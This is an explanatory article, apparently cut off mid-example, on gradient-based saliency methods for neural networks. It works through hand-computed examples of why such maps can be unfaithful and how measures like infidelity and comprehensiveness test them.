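# Gradient-based saliency explanations: how far they can be relied on and how to test them

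## What a gradient saliency map is and how the main methods compute it

A saliency map is a picture or list that scores each part of an input, such as each pixel of a photograph or each word of a sentence, by its importance to one output of a machine learning model. Each score is called an attribution, and any method that produces attributions is an explainer. Gradient saliency maps base their scores on the gradient, which is how steeply the output rises or falls when the input changes slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced the form that became standard for image models, and later gradient methods mostly differ from it in how they compute or process the gradient.

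The model is usually a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes. It receives each input as a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 150,528 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue brightness of every pixel. The classifier passes these through many layers of simple arithmetic, with constants (the weights) learned from labelled examples, and produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Saliency methods usually start from the logit, because the probability of "dog" can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. Simonyan and colleagues gave this reason for preferring logits when they generated images typical of a class.

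Suppose that brightening one pixel by 0.01 raises the logit for "dog" by 0.03. The slope of the logit with respect to that pixel is then about 3. The gradient is the list of all such slopes, one per input number, in the limit of very small changes. Software computes the whole list in one backward pass through the network, from output to input. As a map, the plain gradient is simply

plain gradientᵢ = ∂S(x)/∂xᵢ

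where S is the logit of the chosen class, x is the input and xᵢ is its i-th number.

The reasoning behind a gradient saliency map starts with a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. In such a model, the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but near any given image a linear function approximates it, and the gradient gives that function's weights. A small change to a pixel with a large gradient value therefore changes the score a lot. Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object, but this does not follow from the calculus. To draw the map, they ignored the sign of each gradient value and kept the largest of the three colour values at each pixel.

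Saliency maps have several uses. The first was finding objects. Simonyan and colleagues entered a 2013 localisation contest with boxes derived from saliency maps and had a 46.4% error rate, against the winner's 29.9%, although their network had never trained on object locations. Another use is finding faults in a network or its training data. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search engine, and it reached only 82% accuracy on a more balanced test set. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The researchers counted the pictures and found that 78% of those of doctors showed men and 93% of those of nurses showed women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, the retrained network reached 90%. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) noticed that a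 chemistry model gave identical attributions to atoms with different neighbours, and traced this to a flaw in the network's design. In both cases the researchers used the maps to decide where to look and established the fault with a separate check. Sundararajan and colleagues also proposed a more demanding use, in which eye specialists would consult maps to build trust in a network that grades retinal disease and to decide borderline cases.

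### Sensitivity and contribution

The plain gradient has a blind spot that a very small example exposes. Most image networks contain many copies of a unit called the ReLU, which passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Sundararajan and colleagues considered a "network" with one input and one such unit:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output is 0 at x = 0, rises with slope 1 until it reaches 1 at x = 1, and then stays flat. Suppose we want to explain the output at x = 2, using x = 0 as the baseline, the reference input that stands for "nothing there". The change in x accounts for the entire rise in output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at x = 2 is 0 because the function is flat there. This is called saturation, where an input has already had its full effect, so a small further change does not affect the output.

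Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, looks at the slope along the whole way from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α runs from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from baseline to input. The integral is the average slope along that line, and the factor in front is the distance travelled. In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average is ½. The distance is 2, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the rise in the output.

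The results 0 and 1 are both correct because the two methods measure different quantities. The gradient measures sensitivity, which is how much the output would change if x changed slightly from its current value. Integrated Gradients measures contribution, which is x's share of the change in output from the baseline. Someone who asks whether a pixel "mattered" to a decision usually means something like contribution. Yasin, Hare and Marcu (2024), in *Is Saliency Really Captured by Gradient?*, tested the assumption that sensitivity and contribution coincide, and found that gradients do not necessarily identify the features responsible for a prediction.

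Sensitivity and contribution part ways even where nothing saturates. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, used a linear model of capital after ten years, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, with investments of x₁ = 100,000 and x₂ = 1,000 dollars. The gradient returns the weights, 1.05 and 10, whatever the amounts are. It is the right guide to where the next dollar should go. But of the final 115,000 dollars, the first investment supplied 105,000 and the second 10,000, so the ranking by contribution is the reverse. (The paper prints 1,000 for the second share, a slip that its own total rules out.)

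In a linear model with weights w₁ and w₂, the slope is the same at every point of the path, so each input's average slope is its weight, and Integrated Gradients returns (x₁ − x′₁)w₁ and (x₂ − x′₂)w₂. With a baseline of zero, these are the two amounts above. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) gives this result with an extra factor of one half because of a stray α inside the integral. With that factor, the attributions would sum to 57,500 dollars instead of 115,000.

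They have to account for all of it, because Integrated Gradients obeys a rule called completeness: the attributions sum to the change in output,

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = S(x) − S(x′)

Completeness holds because, at each point of the path, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all inputs, of slope times distance, and adding up those rates from start to finish gives the total change. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) points out that completeness lets us read each attribution as a portion of the change. It also provides a check on the arithmetic, since software replaces the integral with a sum over a number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to come within 5%, but they advise users to compare the total with the actual change in output. This check is useful even on the one-input example, where 20 equal steps give 0.9 and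 300 give 0.993 (counting the slope at the bend as zero).

A cheaper measure of contribution is gradient times input:

gradient × inputᵢ = xᵢ × ∂S(x)/∂xᵢ

Gradient × input was originally meant to make maps sharper, according to Ancona and colleagues. It gives the right shares in the investment model, but in nonlinear models it still has the gradient's problems. Adebayo and colleagues write that it can address saturation, but at x = 2 in the example above it gives 2 × 0 = 0. It is also not complete in general, because its attributions may not sum to the output. For the product x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), it gives each input 1, a total of 2, but the output is only 1. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) observed that if black has the value 0, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognises the ball.

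Completeness requires the attributions to sum to the change in output from the baseline, but it doesn't determine how to divide that change among the inputs. Take the function min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 1, and Integrated Gradients assigns the whole increase to x₁ because x₁ is the smaller number throughout the straight path. The Shapley–Shubik method from economics switches the inputs from their baseline values one at a time, averages over both orders, and assigns ½ to each. Both results satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues, who worked through this example, concede that preferring one is somewhat subjective. The division also depends on the choice of baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions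 and that a map is meaningful only together with the assumptions behind it.

### Methods that smooth or reroute the gradient

A plain gradient map of a photograph tends to look like static, with bright dots scattered over object and background alike. Smilkov and colleagues offered an explanation. They followed the slope for a single pixel while changing an image so slightly that no person could see the difference, and the slope swung widely although the classification stayed correct throughout. Training rewards right answers and puts no pressure on slopes to vary smoothly. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image many times and averages the maps:

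SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × Σⱼ M(x + gⱼ)

Here M is the map from any other explainer, usually the plain gradient, and each gⱼ is a fresh sample of noise. They found that noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked best and saw little gain beyond 50 samples. SmoothGrad on the plain gradient still measures sensitivity, averaged over a neighbourhood. In the saturation example, with noise whose standard deviation is 0.4, only about 6 noisy copies in 1,000 land on the sloping part, so SmoothGrad gives about 0.006.

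Guided Backpropagation changes the backward pass itself. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, wanted to see which details of an image activate a given unit high up in a network. At every ReLU, the signal R that arrives from the layer above continues downward as

R′ = R × 1(z > 0) × 1(R > 0)

where z is the number that entered the ReLU on the forward pass and 1(…) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Ordinary backpropagation has only the first condition. If two active units receive signals of 0.4 and −0.5, the plain gradient passes both on, while Guided Backpropagation passes 0.4 and discards the other. Discarding negative signals removes whatever would lower the activation, and the pictures come out strikingly clean. The result is no longer the slope of anything, and Springenberg and colleagues say plainly that their method does not compute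 a true gradient.

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass early. It applies to convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors over the image; each detector produces a coarse grid, a feature map, that records where its pattern occurred. Selvaraju and colleagues take the last layer of such grids, A₁, A₂ and so on, and compute

βₖ = average over all positions (i, j) of ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Grad-CAM(i, j) = ReLU( Σₖ βₖ Aₖ(i, j) )

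The first line weights each detector by how strongly the class logit responds to it. The second line adds up the detectors' grids using those weights and sets negative totals to zero, since they probably belong to other classes. The resulting map is only 14 by 14 cells in the paper's main network, so it is enlarged to cover the full image. Grad-CAM is meant to separate classes. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the "cat" map should cover the cat and leave out the dog, which Guided Backpropagation largely fails to do. Multiplying the two methods' maps gives Guided Grad-CAM, which shows fine detail inside the region that Grad-CAM highlights.

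Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the logit and distributes it backward through the network, layer by layer. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that the contributions within every layer sum to that logit. AttnLRP extends LRP to transformers, the networks behind current language models. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) implements a similar method by multiplying the input by a gradient computed with altered rules at the attention and normalisation layers.

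### Faithfulness and plausibility

Many explainers are available, so users need a reason to prefer one map to another. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Someone who tries several explainers will often find one that produces the map they expected.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does with a given input. Plausibility is how well the explanation matches what a person expects to see. The doctor and nurse network shows how the two can differ. It relied on hair and faces, so a faithful map would look wrong to anyone who expected uniforms and instruments. A map that highlighted the uniform would have been more plausible but less faithful, and it would have hidden the fault.

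A convincing picture is therefore weak evidence about the network. If the map for "dog" covers the dog, it matches what the viewer could already see in the photograph, and the viewer has learned nothing yet about the network. Objects also tend to stand out from their surroundings, so a procedure can highlight them without using the model. Adebayo and colleagues showed that a simple edge detector makes pictures much like those of some saliency methods. Ancona and colleagues warn that human judges will favour methods that meet their expectations over methods that may reflect the network better.

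That bias affects some of the evidence for the methods above. Smilkov and colleagues compared SmoothGrad with competing methods on 200 random images and preferred maps that highlighted the object rather than the background. This standard would count against a faithful map of a network that relies on the background. They acknowledged that there is no ground truth for such maps and that scattered pixels might really be central to how a network decides. Their comparison is good evidence that SmoothGrad maps are easier to read, but it doesn't establish whether they are more accurate.

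In an example from the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, a network labelled a photograph of a dog beside a book as "greyhound" with 35% probability. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad highlighted the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM highlighted only the book. Grad-CAM may have failed, but its map would be correct if the network had really used the book. Sundararajan and colleagues also noted that when a map looks wrong, the fault may lie with the model or with the explainer, and they could not think of an empirical test that reliably told the two apart.

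A more attractive saliency map can be harder to interpret correctly. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 43 online workers maps of photographs that contained two kinds of object, and asked which of the two each map depicted. The workers were right 44% of the time with Guided Backpropagation and 53% with Deconvolution, an older method that makes less attractive pictures. To measure faithfulness without human judges, the researchers covered patches of each image, recorded how much the network's score changed, and compared those changes with the maps. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Grad-CAM did better, but a correlation that low gives little reason to trust any single map.

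## Why gradients follow local changes in intensity rather than meaning

Gradient maps of photographs often look like rough line drawings of the object. A network that has learned nothing about objects can also produce these outlines, so an outline alone doesn't show that the network has recognised the object. Adebayo and colleagues demonstrated this with a convolutional network small enough to differentiate by hand.

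### A network with one filter

The network slides a single 3 by 3 filter over a greyscale image. At each position it multiplies the nine pixels under the filter by the nine weights and adds up the products. A ReLU sets negative totals to zero, and the output S is the plain sum of everything that remains:

z(i, j) = Σₖ Σₘ w(k, m) × x(i + k, j + m), where k and m take the values −1, 0 and 1

S = Σ ReLU(z(i, j)), summed over all positions

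Each pixel lies under the filter at nine positions, so it affects nine units. If a unit is active, meaning that its z is above zero, a small change in the pixel reaches the output multiplied by the corresponding weight. If the unit is inactive, the change has no effect. The gradient at a pixel is therefore

∂S/∂x(i, j) = Σₖ Σₘ w(k, m) × a(i − k, j − m)

where a is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one. The brightness of the pixel does not appear in this formula. It matters only through the on-or-off states of nine units, so away from the border the whole map can contain at most 2⁹ = 512 different values. In an evenly lit region all nine units receive the same total and are all on or all off, which gives every pixel the same gradient. Near an edge some units are on and others off, and the gradient takes a different value. This is why edges stand out.

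The same thing happens in one dimension, where the numbers are easy to follow. Take the filter (−1, 0, 1), which subtracts the left neighbour from the right one, and the signal 0 0 0 1 1 1, which is dark on the left and bright on the right. The filter fits at the four inner positions and gives 0, 1, 1 and 0. Two units are active, so the output is

S = (x₄ − x₂) + (x₅ − x₃) = 2

and the gradient is (0, −1, −1, 1, 1, 0). Only the four pixels around the edge have non-zero values. Adding a constant brightness, which turns the signal into 5 5 5 6 6 6, leaves the differences and hence the gradient unchanged. Contrast drops out as well. For the signal 0 0 0 0.01 0.01 0.01 the output falls to 0.02, but the gradient is the same as before, so a faint shadow scores as high as a sharp outline. If the edge runs the other way, as in 1 1 1 0 0 0, both units switch off and the gradient is zero everywhere.

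The example's result depends on how units at zero are treated and on the choice of filter. The example counts a unit as active only above zero, as common software does, whereas Adebayo and colleagues also count units at exactly zero. Under their convention all four units are active and the gradient becomes (−1, −1, 0, 0, 1, 1), so the edge disappears and only the ends of the signal stand out. Exact zeros are rare in photographs, but slight camera noise on a blank wall pushes the differences a little above or below zero, which switches units on and off at random. Because the gradient does not depend on the amount of contrast, the resulting speckle is as strong as an outline. With the averaging filter (1, 1, 1) and an image with no black, every unit is active and the gradient is 3 at every pixel away from the ends. The edge effect requires a convolution whose weights have mixed signs, a narrower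 condition than the convolutional structure to which Adebayo and colleagues attribute it.

### Multiplying by the input

For the signal 0 0 0 1 1 1, gradient times input gives the map (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0). The dark side of the edge vanishes because its pixels are zero, as with the black ball that Smilkov and colleagues described, although the output responds just as strongly to the dark pixels as to the bright ones. For the brightened signal 5 5 5 6 6 6, it gives (0, −5, −5, 6, 6, 0), so the dark side reappears even though neither the output nor the gradient has changed.

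Integrated Gradients behaves similarly. It gives (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0) with a black baseline and (0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) with a white one. Both maps sum to 2, the correct change in output, but their nonzero values are on opposite sides of the edge.

Multiplying the gradient by the input can also produce a map that looks meaningful when the gradient contributes nothing. Adebayo and colleagues kept an image fixed, replaced the gradient with random numbers, and compared the products from two independent random draws. The structure of the image dominated, especially in sparse images such as handwritten digits on a black background. The background pixels are zero, so the product is zero there too, and a recognisable digit appears whatever numbers replace the gradient. Integrated Gradients, some forms of LRP, and DeepLIFT, a related method that passes back differences from a baseline, all approximate a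 product with the input in ReLU networks. Their maps can therefore keep the shape of the object even when the network's weights have been scrambled, which a later section examines.

### From one layer to a deep network

The derivation for one filter proves that outlines can appear without any learned knowledge, but not that the outlines in a deep network's maps arise the same way. Adebayo and colleagues only conjecture that they do: "Perhaps a similar principle applies for stacked convolutional layers."

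Gradients can be unreliable even in a shallow network. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, analysed a network with one layer of many random filters and a final sum that gives each unit its own random weight. They proved that its plain gradient approaches pure noise as the number of filters grows. About half of the filters are active in any patch, flat or not, and each active unit passes back a different random weight, so neighbouring pixels receive unrelated totals. An experiment with 256 filters and a photograph of a tabby cat produced the predicted noise. The edges in the one-filter network therefore depend on the equal weights in its final sum.

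In a trained network, the filters nearest the input are typically edge detectors. Their units switch on and off at edges, which could leave a trace in the map. But training also sets the weights that carry the signal from the layers above, and the one-filter calculation omits them. Nie and colleagues suggest that these weights favour particular pixels and so let the plain gradient highlight pixels relevant to the class. They consider this explanation likely but do not prove it.

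Depth alone can make a network's gradient change erratically between nearby inputs. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) built untrained networks that take a single number as input, with 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer, and computed the slope of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. The slope changed gradually from one input to the next in networks with one hidden layer, but with 24 layers it looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to its neighbours.

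Their explanation rests on counting paths. The slope of a ReLU network is a sum over all routes from input to output. A route contributes the product of its weights if every unit along it is active, and otherwise contributes nothing. Take two different inputs, and suppose that in each layer half the units are active for each input and a quarter are active for both. Of the routes that are active for the first input, half drop out at every layer for the second, so after L layers only a fraction 1/2ᴸ is active for both. Different routes have uncorrelated random weights, which leaves the shared routes as the only source of agreement. The correlation between the two slopes is therefore

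correlation = 1/2ᴸ

or about 0.001 for 10 layers and 0.00000006 for 24.

The correlation falls much more slowly in residual networks, which have skip connections that add the input of a block of layers to its output. With batch normalisation, which rescales activity between layers, it falls roughly as 1/√L, where L is the number of layers, so it is about 0.1 at 100 layers. Balduzzi and colleagues found that, on small photographs, the gradients of convolutional networks quickly lost their structure with depth, but the structure was still apparent in residual networks at 50 layers.

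In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues name gradient shattering as a cause of noisy saliency maps. The theorem supports this only indirectly, because it concerns slopes at different inputs, whereas the speckle in a map is a difference between neighbouring pixels of one input. The theorem also covers networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to lessen during training. The fluctuating slopes that Smilkov and colleagues observed are more relevant, since they came from a trained network that classified the image correctly.

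The architecture may also contribute. According to *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025), work on a method called FORGrad traced the noise mainly to max-pooling and striding. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small block, so the backward pass sends the block's whole signal to that value's position. Striding moves a filter several pixels at a time, so the filter covers some pixels more often than others. FORGrad removes the resulting fine-grained pattern with a low-pass filter, which keeps only gradual variation. This makes the map smoother, but it also removes any real fine detail in the gradient.

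### Backward rules that redraw the image

Guided Backpropagation gives much cleaner pictures than the plain gradient. Nie and colleagues explained this by showing that, in their network with random filters, it approximately recovers the input image, whichever class the user asks about.

A patch of two pixels, one bright and one dark, shows the mechanism. Write it as (1, 0), and suppose that four filters have the weights (1, 2), (1, −2), (1, 3) and (1, 1). Each gives 1 on this patch, so all four units are active. Let the signals that arrive from the layer above be 1, 1, −1 and −1. The plain gradient multiplies each filter by its signal and adds up the results:

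(1, 2) + (1, −2) − (1, 3) − (1, 1) = (0, −4)

This points to the dark pixel alone. Guided Backpropagation discards the two negative signals and adds only the first two filters:

(1, 2) + (1, −2) = (2, 0)

The result is the patch with every value doubled. These numbers are hand-picked, but the same happens on average with many random filters, because a filter is active only if its weights point partly in the direction of the patch. The active filters therefore share a component in that direction. These shared components add up when all the signals are positive, while the rest of the weights cancel. If the signals have mixed signs, the shared components cancel too.

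Small patches are easier to recover than large ones. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters are enough to accurately recover a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours. In a network whose units each connect to the whole image, even 70,000 units gave a worse picture than 64 filters did in the convolutional network.

Training weakens the effect without removing it. The learned filters suppress some patches, such as those without edges, and Guided Backpropagation recovers the rest. In VGG-16, a widely used 16-layer network, the Guided Backpropagation map still barely depended on the class. Nie and colleagues computed maps for two random classes on each of 10,000 photographs, and the two maps differed far more with the plain gradient than with Guided Backpropagation. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat.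 The plain gradient map changed greatly, while the Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same, so the plain gradient was clearly more informative about the decision, although its maps are noisier.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, identified a related fault in methods that pass back only positive contributions. These include some versions of LRP. At each layer such a method multiplies the signal by a table of non-negative numbers, and a long product of such tables tends to squeeze every starting signal into the same direction. Suppose that every layer applies the rule

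new first value = 0.8 × first + 0.3 × second

new second value = 0.2 × first + 0.7 × second

and that the signal starts as (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog". After one layer the two signals are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7). After ten they are (0.6004, 0.3996) and (0.5994, 0.4006), and a viewer could not tell the resulting maps apart. The last layers, which decide between cat and dog, have lost nearly all influence on the picture. Negative numbers can prevent this, because they allow signals to cancel.

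Sixt and colleagues measured the effect on 200 images with VGG-16 and ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network. They sent pairs of random signals backward and recorded how closely each pair aligned. With most of the modified rules, the pairs converged to a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. Maps for the correct class and for a random class were also nearly identical, with a structural similarity very close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the methods that did not converge. DeepLIFT did not converge because it lets positive and negative contributions affect each other, and when the researchers removed this interaction, it converged as well. The basic form of LRP, which is equivalent to gradient times input in simple ReLU networks, did not converge, so the criticism applies to particular backward rules and not to all forms of LRP.

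Users did not notice sooner that saliency maps can ignore the class because, as Sixt and colleagues point out, standard test images show a single object, so such a map still highlights the right object.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, propose one explanation for both faults. They argue that Guided Backpropagation and the positive-only rules all filter out negative terms, which pulls the map towards the input at every layer. Randomising the upper layers' weights does not disturb this process, so the map hardly changes. They tested this explanation by deleting most of the upper weights instead of randomising them, and the maps lost much of their content. This counts against a strong reading of the result from Sixt and colleagues, in which the upper layers have no influence at all. However, Sixt and colleagues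 had already noted that convergence in convolutional layers is partly local, so upper layers can still dim or brighten whole regions, which may explain some of the loss.

Zheng and colleagues also traced where a trained VGG-16 loses different kinds of information. The layers nearest the input discard colour but keep edges and textures, and higher layers discard the background. They conclude that such maps show the input information a network uses and should not be read as scores of importance. The maps are therefore more useful than plain copies of the image, but they still lack sensitivity to the class.

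### Different gradients for the same classifier

The problems so far come from noise or from modified backward rules. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, raise an objection to the plain gradient itself, even when the computation is perfect. The softmax computes the probability of class i from the logits as

pᵢ = exp(Sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ)

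Adding the same function g(x) to every logit multiplies the softmax numerator and every term in its denominator by exp(g(x)). This factor cancels, so the probabilities stay the same for every input. But the gradient of each logit changes from ∂Sᵢ/∂x to ∂Sᵢ/∂x + ∂g/∂x.

Suppose that a network gives "cat" a logit of 2 and "dog" a logit of 1, which makes the probability of "cat" 73% if there are no other classes. Now add to both logits a term g, equal to 100 times the brightness of one corner pixel. If that brightness is 0.5, the logits become 52 and 51, and the probability is still 73%. But the map for either class now has an extra 100 at the corner pixel, which may be far larger than every other value in the map. With a suitable choice of g, the map for a given image can be any picture.

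This argument shows that the classifier's behaviour does not determine its logit gradients. Training does not determine them either, since the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities and is the same with or without g. The argument does not show that typical maps are arbitrary, because nobody adds a function like g in ordinary practice.

One response is to take the gradient of the difference between two logits, such as "cat" minus "dog", because g cancels out. This shift doesn't affect the gradient of the loss either, but that gradient shrinks towards zero when the network is confident. Srinivas and Fleuret also show that a tiny, rapid ripple in the loss can greatly change its gradient. For example, a ripple of height 0.001 can add slopes of 100 if it oscillates fast enough.

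If logit gradients could be anything, why do they often look structured? Srinivas and Fleuret's answer starts from a second way to read a logit. A classifier's logits also define a model of what images of each class look like, in which a higher logit means a more typical image. If all classes are equally common, then

Sᵢ(x) = log p(x | class i) + a constant

and the logit gradient is the direction in which the image would become more typical of the class. The hypothesis is that gradients look sensible when this implicit model happens to resemble the real distribution of images.

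To test this, they trained versions of an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One version had a training term called score matching, which pulls the implicit model towards the real distribution, another had a term that pushes it away, and a third had a penalty on large gradients. They then generated images from each network by following its gradients, and checked how often a separately trained classifier recognised the intended class.

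| Training | Accuracy on test photographs | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| With score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| With the opposite term | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| With a penalty on large gradients | 76.60% | 80.07% |

The gradient maps followed the same pattern, looking cleanest for the networks with score matching or the gradient penalty and noisiest for the network with the opposite term. The researchers also replaced the pixels that had the smallest gradients with the image's average value and measured the remaining accuracy. The network with the opposite term again did worst. The researchers then used the gradients of all four networks to choose which pixels to remove for the ordinary network. Gradients from the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks identified the pixels that network could do without better than its own gradients did.

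This last result raises doubts about treating a gradient map as a description of one particular network. Gradients could partly describe the images, which all four networks have in common, but a simpler explanation is that the borrowed gradients were less noisy. The penalty on large gradients is not designed to model images, yet it produced the most recognisable images. The ordinary network's implicit model was also a poor model of the data, since it scored noisy images as more typical than real photographs. The experiment shows that changing the implicit model changes the quality of the maps, but Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge that it does not explain why ordinary training gives maps any structure. They advise practitioners to avoid logit gradients for interpretation, or to use them only with networks trained in one of the two ways that improved the maps. A later section covers adversarially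 trained networks, which also tend to have cleaner gradients.

### Where gradients and edges are informative

The plain gradient is still an exact measure of how sensitive the output is to small changes in each pixel. In the one-filter network, brightening the fourth pixel by 0.01 raises the output by 0.01, as the map indicates. An edge map is the right explanation of that network, because the network computes only rises in brightness, but the outline does not show that the network has recognised an object. Sarpong and Commey make the general point that attribution fails when people use a method to answer a question it was not designed for. The softmax argument also limits what the gradient can explain, because the gradient is exact for the logit but may not reflect what changes the probabilities.

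Edges can also be real evidence. A hairline fracture on an X-ray is an edge, and a network that finds fractures should respond to it. Sixt and colleagues give the example of diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, where small local features are predictive, so a map that loses information from the later layers may do little harm. They suggest the loss matters more for everyday photographs, because convolutional networks tend to rely on texture more than shape, classifying a cat with elephant skin as "elephant", while the modified backward rules draw contours. In microscope images of tissue, according to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), slight colour changes and scanner noise often lead to maps that emphasise edges or imaging artefacts instead of meaningful tissue features. The map alone is not enough to determine which of these cases applies.

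Maps from deeper layers are less tied to edges and are often better than plain gradients for photographs, but not for every network or type of image. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, explains that the late feature maps used by Grad-CAM tend to carry more information about the class than gradients at single pixels do. Kowsar and colleagues compared 11 explainers on 5,000 photographs and averaged each one's rank over six measures, with lower ranks being better. Grad-CAM averaged 2.67 on ResNet-50 and 2.17 on a vision transformer, while the plain gradient averaged 8.50 and 7.00. The advantage disappeared on CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, where Grad-CAM averaged 6.17 and the plain gradient 5.83. On CT scans with ResNet-50, the plain gradient tied for first place and Grad-CAM came last.

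With vision transformers, the low-level pattern is often the grid of patches instead of edges. These models cut the image into square patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers with a fixed linear calculation, and then let the patches exchange information through attention. The linear calculation has no ReLU that switches on or off at an edge, so the one-filter argument does not apply. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) compared two residual networks with a transformer that uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels, in maps that trace a prediction back to pixels of a training image. The transformer's maps were consistently blocky, and values often looked uniform within a patch. *DAVE* (2026) separates out a more stable part of the transformer's gradient to reduce these artefacts.

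Maps from deeper layers of transformers can also show a grid. In *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), three transformer-based networks ended in a layer of 7 by 7 cells, which Grad-CAM enlarged by a factor of 32 to cover the image. The resulting square blocks followed the cell boundaries and were unrelated to the object. One of these networks computes attention within local windows. Its plain gradient maps had no such blocks but showed a finer texture that seemed to line up with the windows. The researchers did not measure this alignment.

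The label "Grad-CAM" is also less precise for transformers. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) reviewed published adaptations and found several that apply gradients directly to the attention values, whereas the original method averages gradients into one weight per feature map. The original method shows which patch features support the class score, while the attention-based versions can reflect how strongly the network's summary token, which collects information for the final classification, connects to each patch.

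## Stating what the map is supposed to show before testing it

A saliency map gives each part of an input a number, but that number can stand for several things. Suppose a map for the output "pneumonia" highlights a patch of a chest X-ray. A user could take this to mean that slight changes in the patch would change the score (local slope), that the patch accounts for a large share of the score, that the patch alone would be enough to produce the answer, or that the network could not have reached the answer without it. Any of these claims can be true while the others are false, so evidence for one is weak evidence for the rest. Evaluators should therefore write down which claim they are testing before they start.

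Which claim matters often depends on what the map is for. A developer who suspects that the network uses a hospital's label in the corner of the scan wants to know whether the network's output depends on that label. A radiologist may want to know whether the highlighted tissue justifies the diagnosis, which is closer to asking whether that tissue is sufficient evidence.

### Measures for different claims

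For claims about how the score changes, Yeh and co-workers introduced a measure called infidelity. In Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, the tester changes the input in various ways, uses the attributions to predict each change in the score, and averages the squared errors:

infidelity = average over I of ( Σᵢ Iᵢaᵢ − [S(x) − S(x − I)] )²

Here S(x) is the score of the input x, I is the change subtracted from the input, and aᵢ is the attribution of part i per unit of change. Lower values are better, and zero means every prediction was exact.

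The formula does not specify which changes to make to the input, and Yeh and colleagues proved that this choice determines which explainer does best. For tiny changes to one input value at a time, the plain gradient does best. If the only change replaces the whole input with a baseline, any complete method is perfect, including Integrated Gradients. If values are blanked out one at a time, the best explainer is occlusion, which scores each value by the resulting drop in output. If random groups of values are blanked out in a particular way, the best explainer is Shapley values, the general form of the Shapley–Shubik method from the first section.

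Two other measures suit explanations that select some parts of the input and leave out the rest. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined them for text classifiers, with the predicted class's probability as the score. For a selected set of words R,

sufficiency(R) = S(x) − S(only R)

comprehensiveness(R) = S(x) − S(x without R)

Sufficiency is the loss from keeping only the selected words, and comprehensiveness is the loss from deleting them, so a good explanation has low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness. Some later work reverses the sign of sufficiency, so published tables are easy to misread.

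A saliency map scores every word, so the tester first has to select words from it. DeYoung and colleagues took as many of the top-ranked words as human annotators had marked on average in the dataset. They also averaged the results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, and compared them with results from random rankings. They did not consider the choice of measure settled.

### How the measures disagree

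Suppose a classifier gives an input a score of 0.6 if it contains part A, part B or both, plus 0.4 if it contains part C. The input to be explained contains all three parts, so its score is 1.

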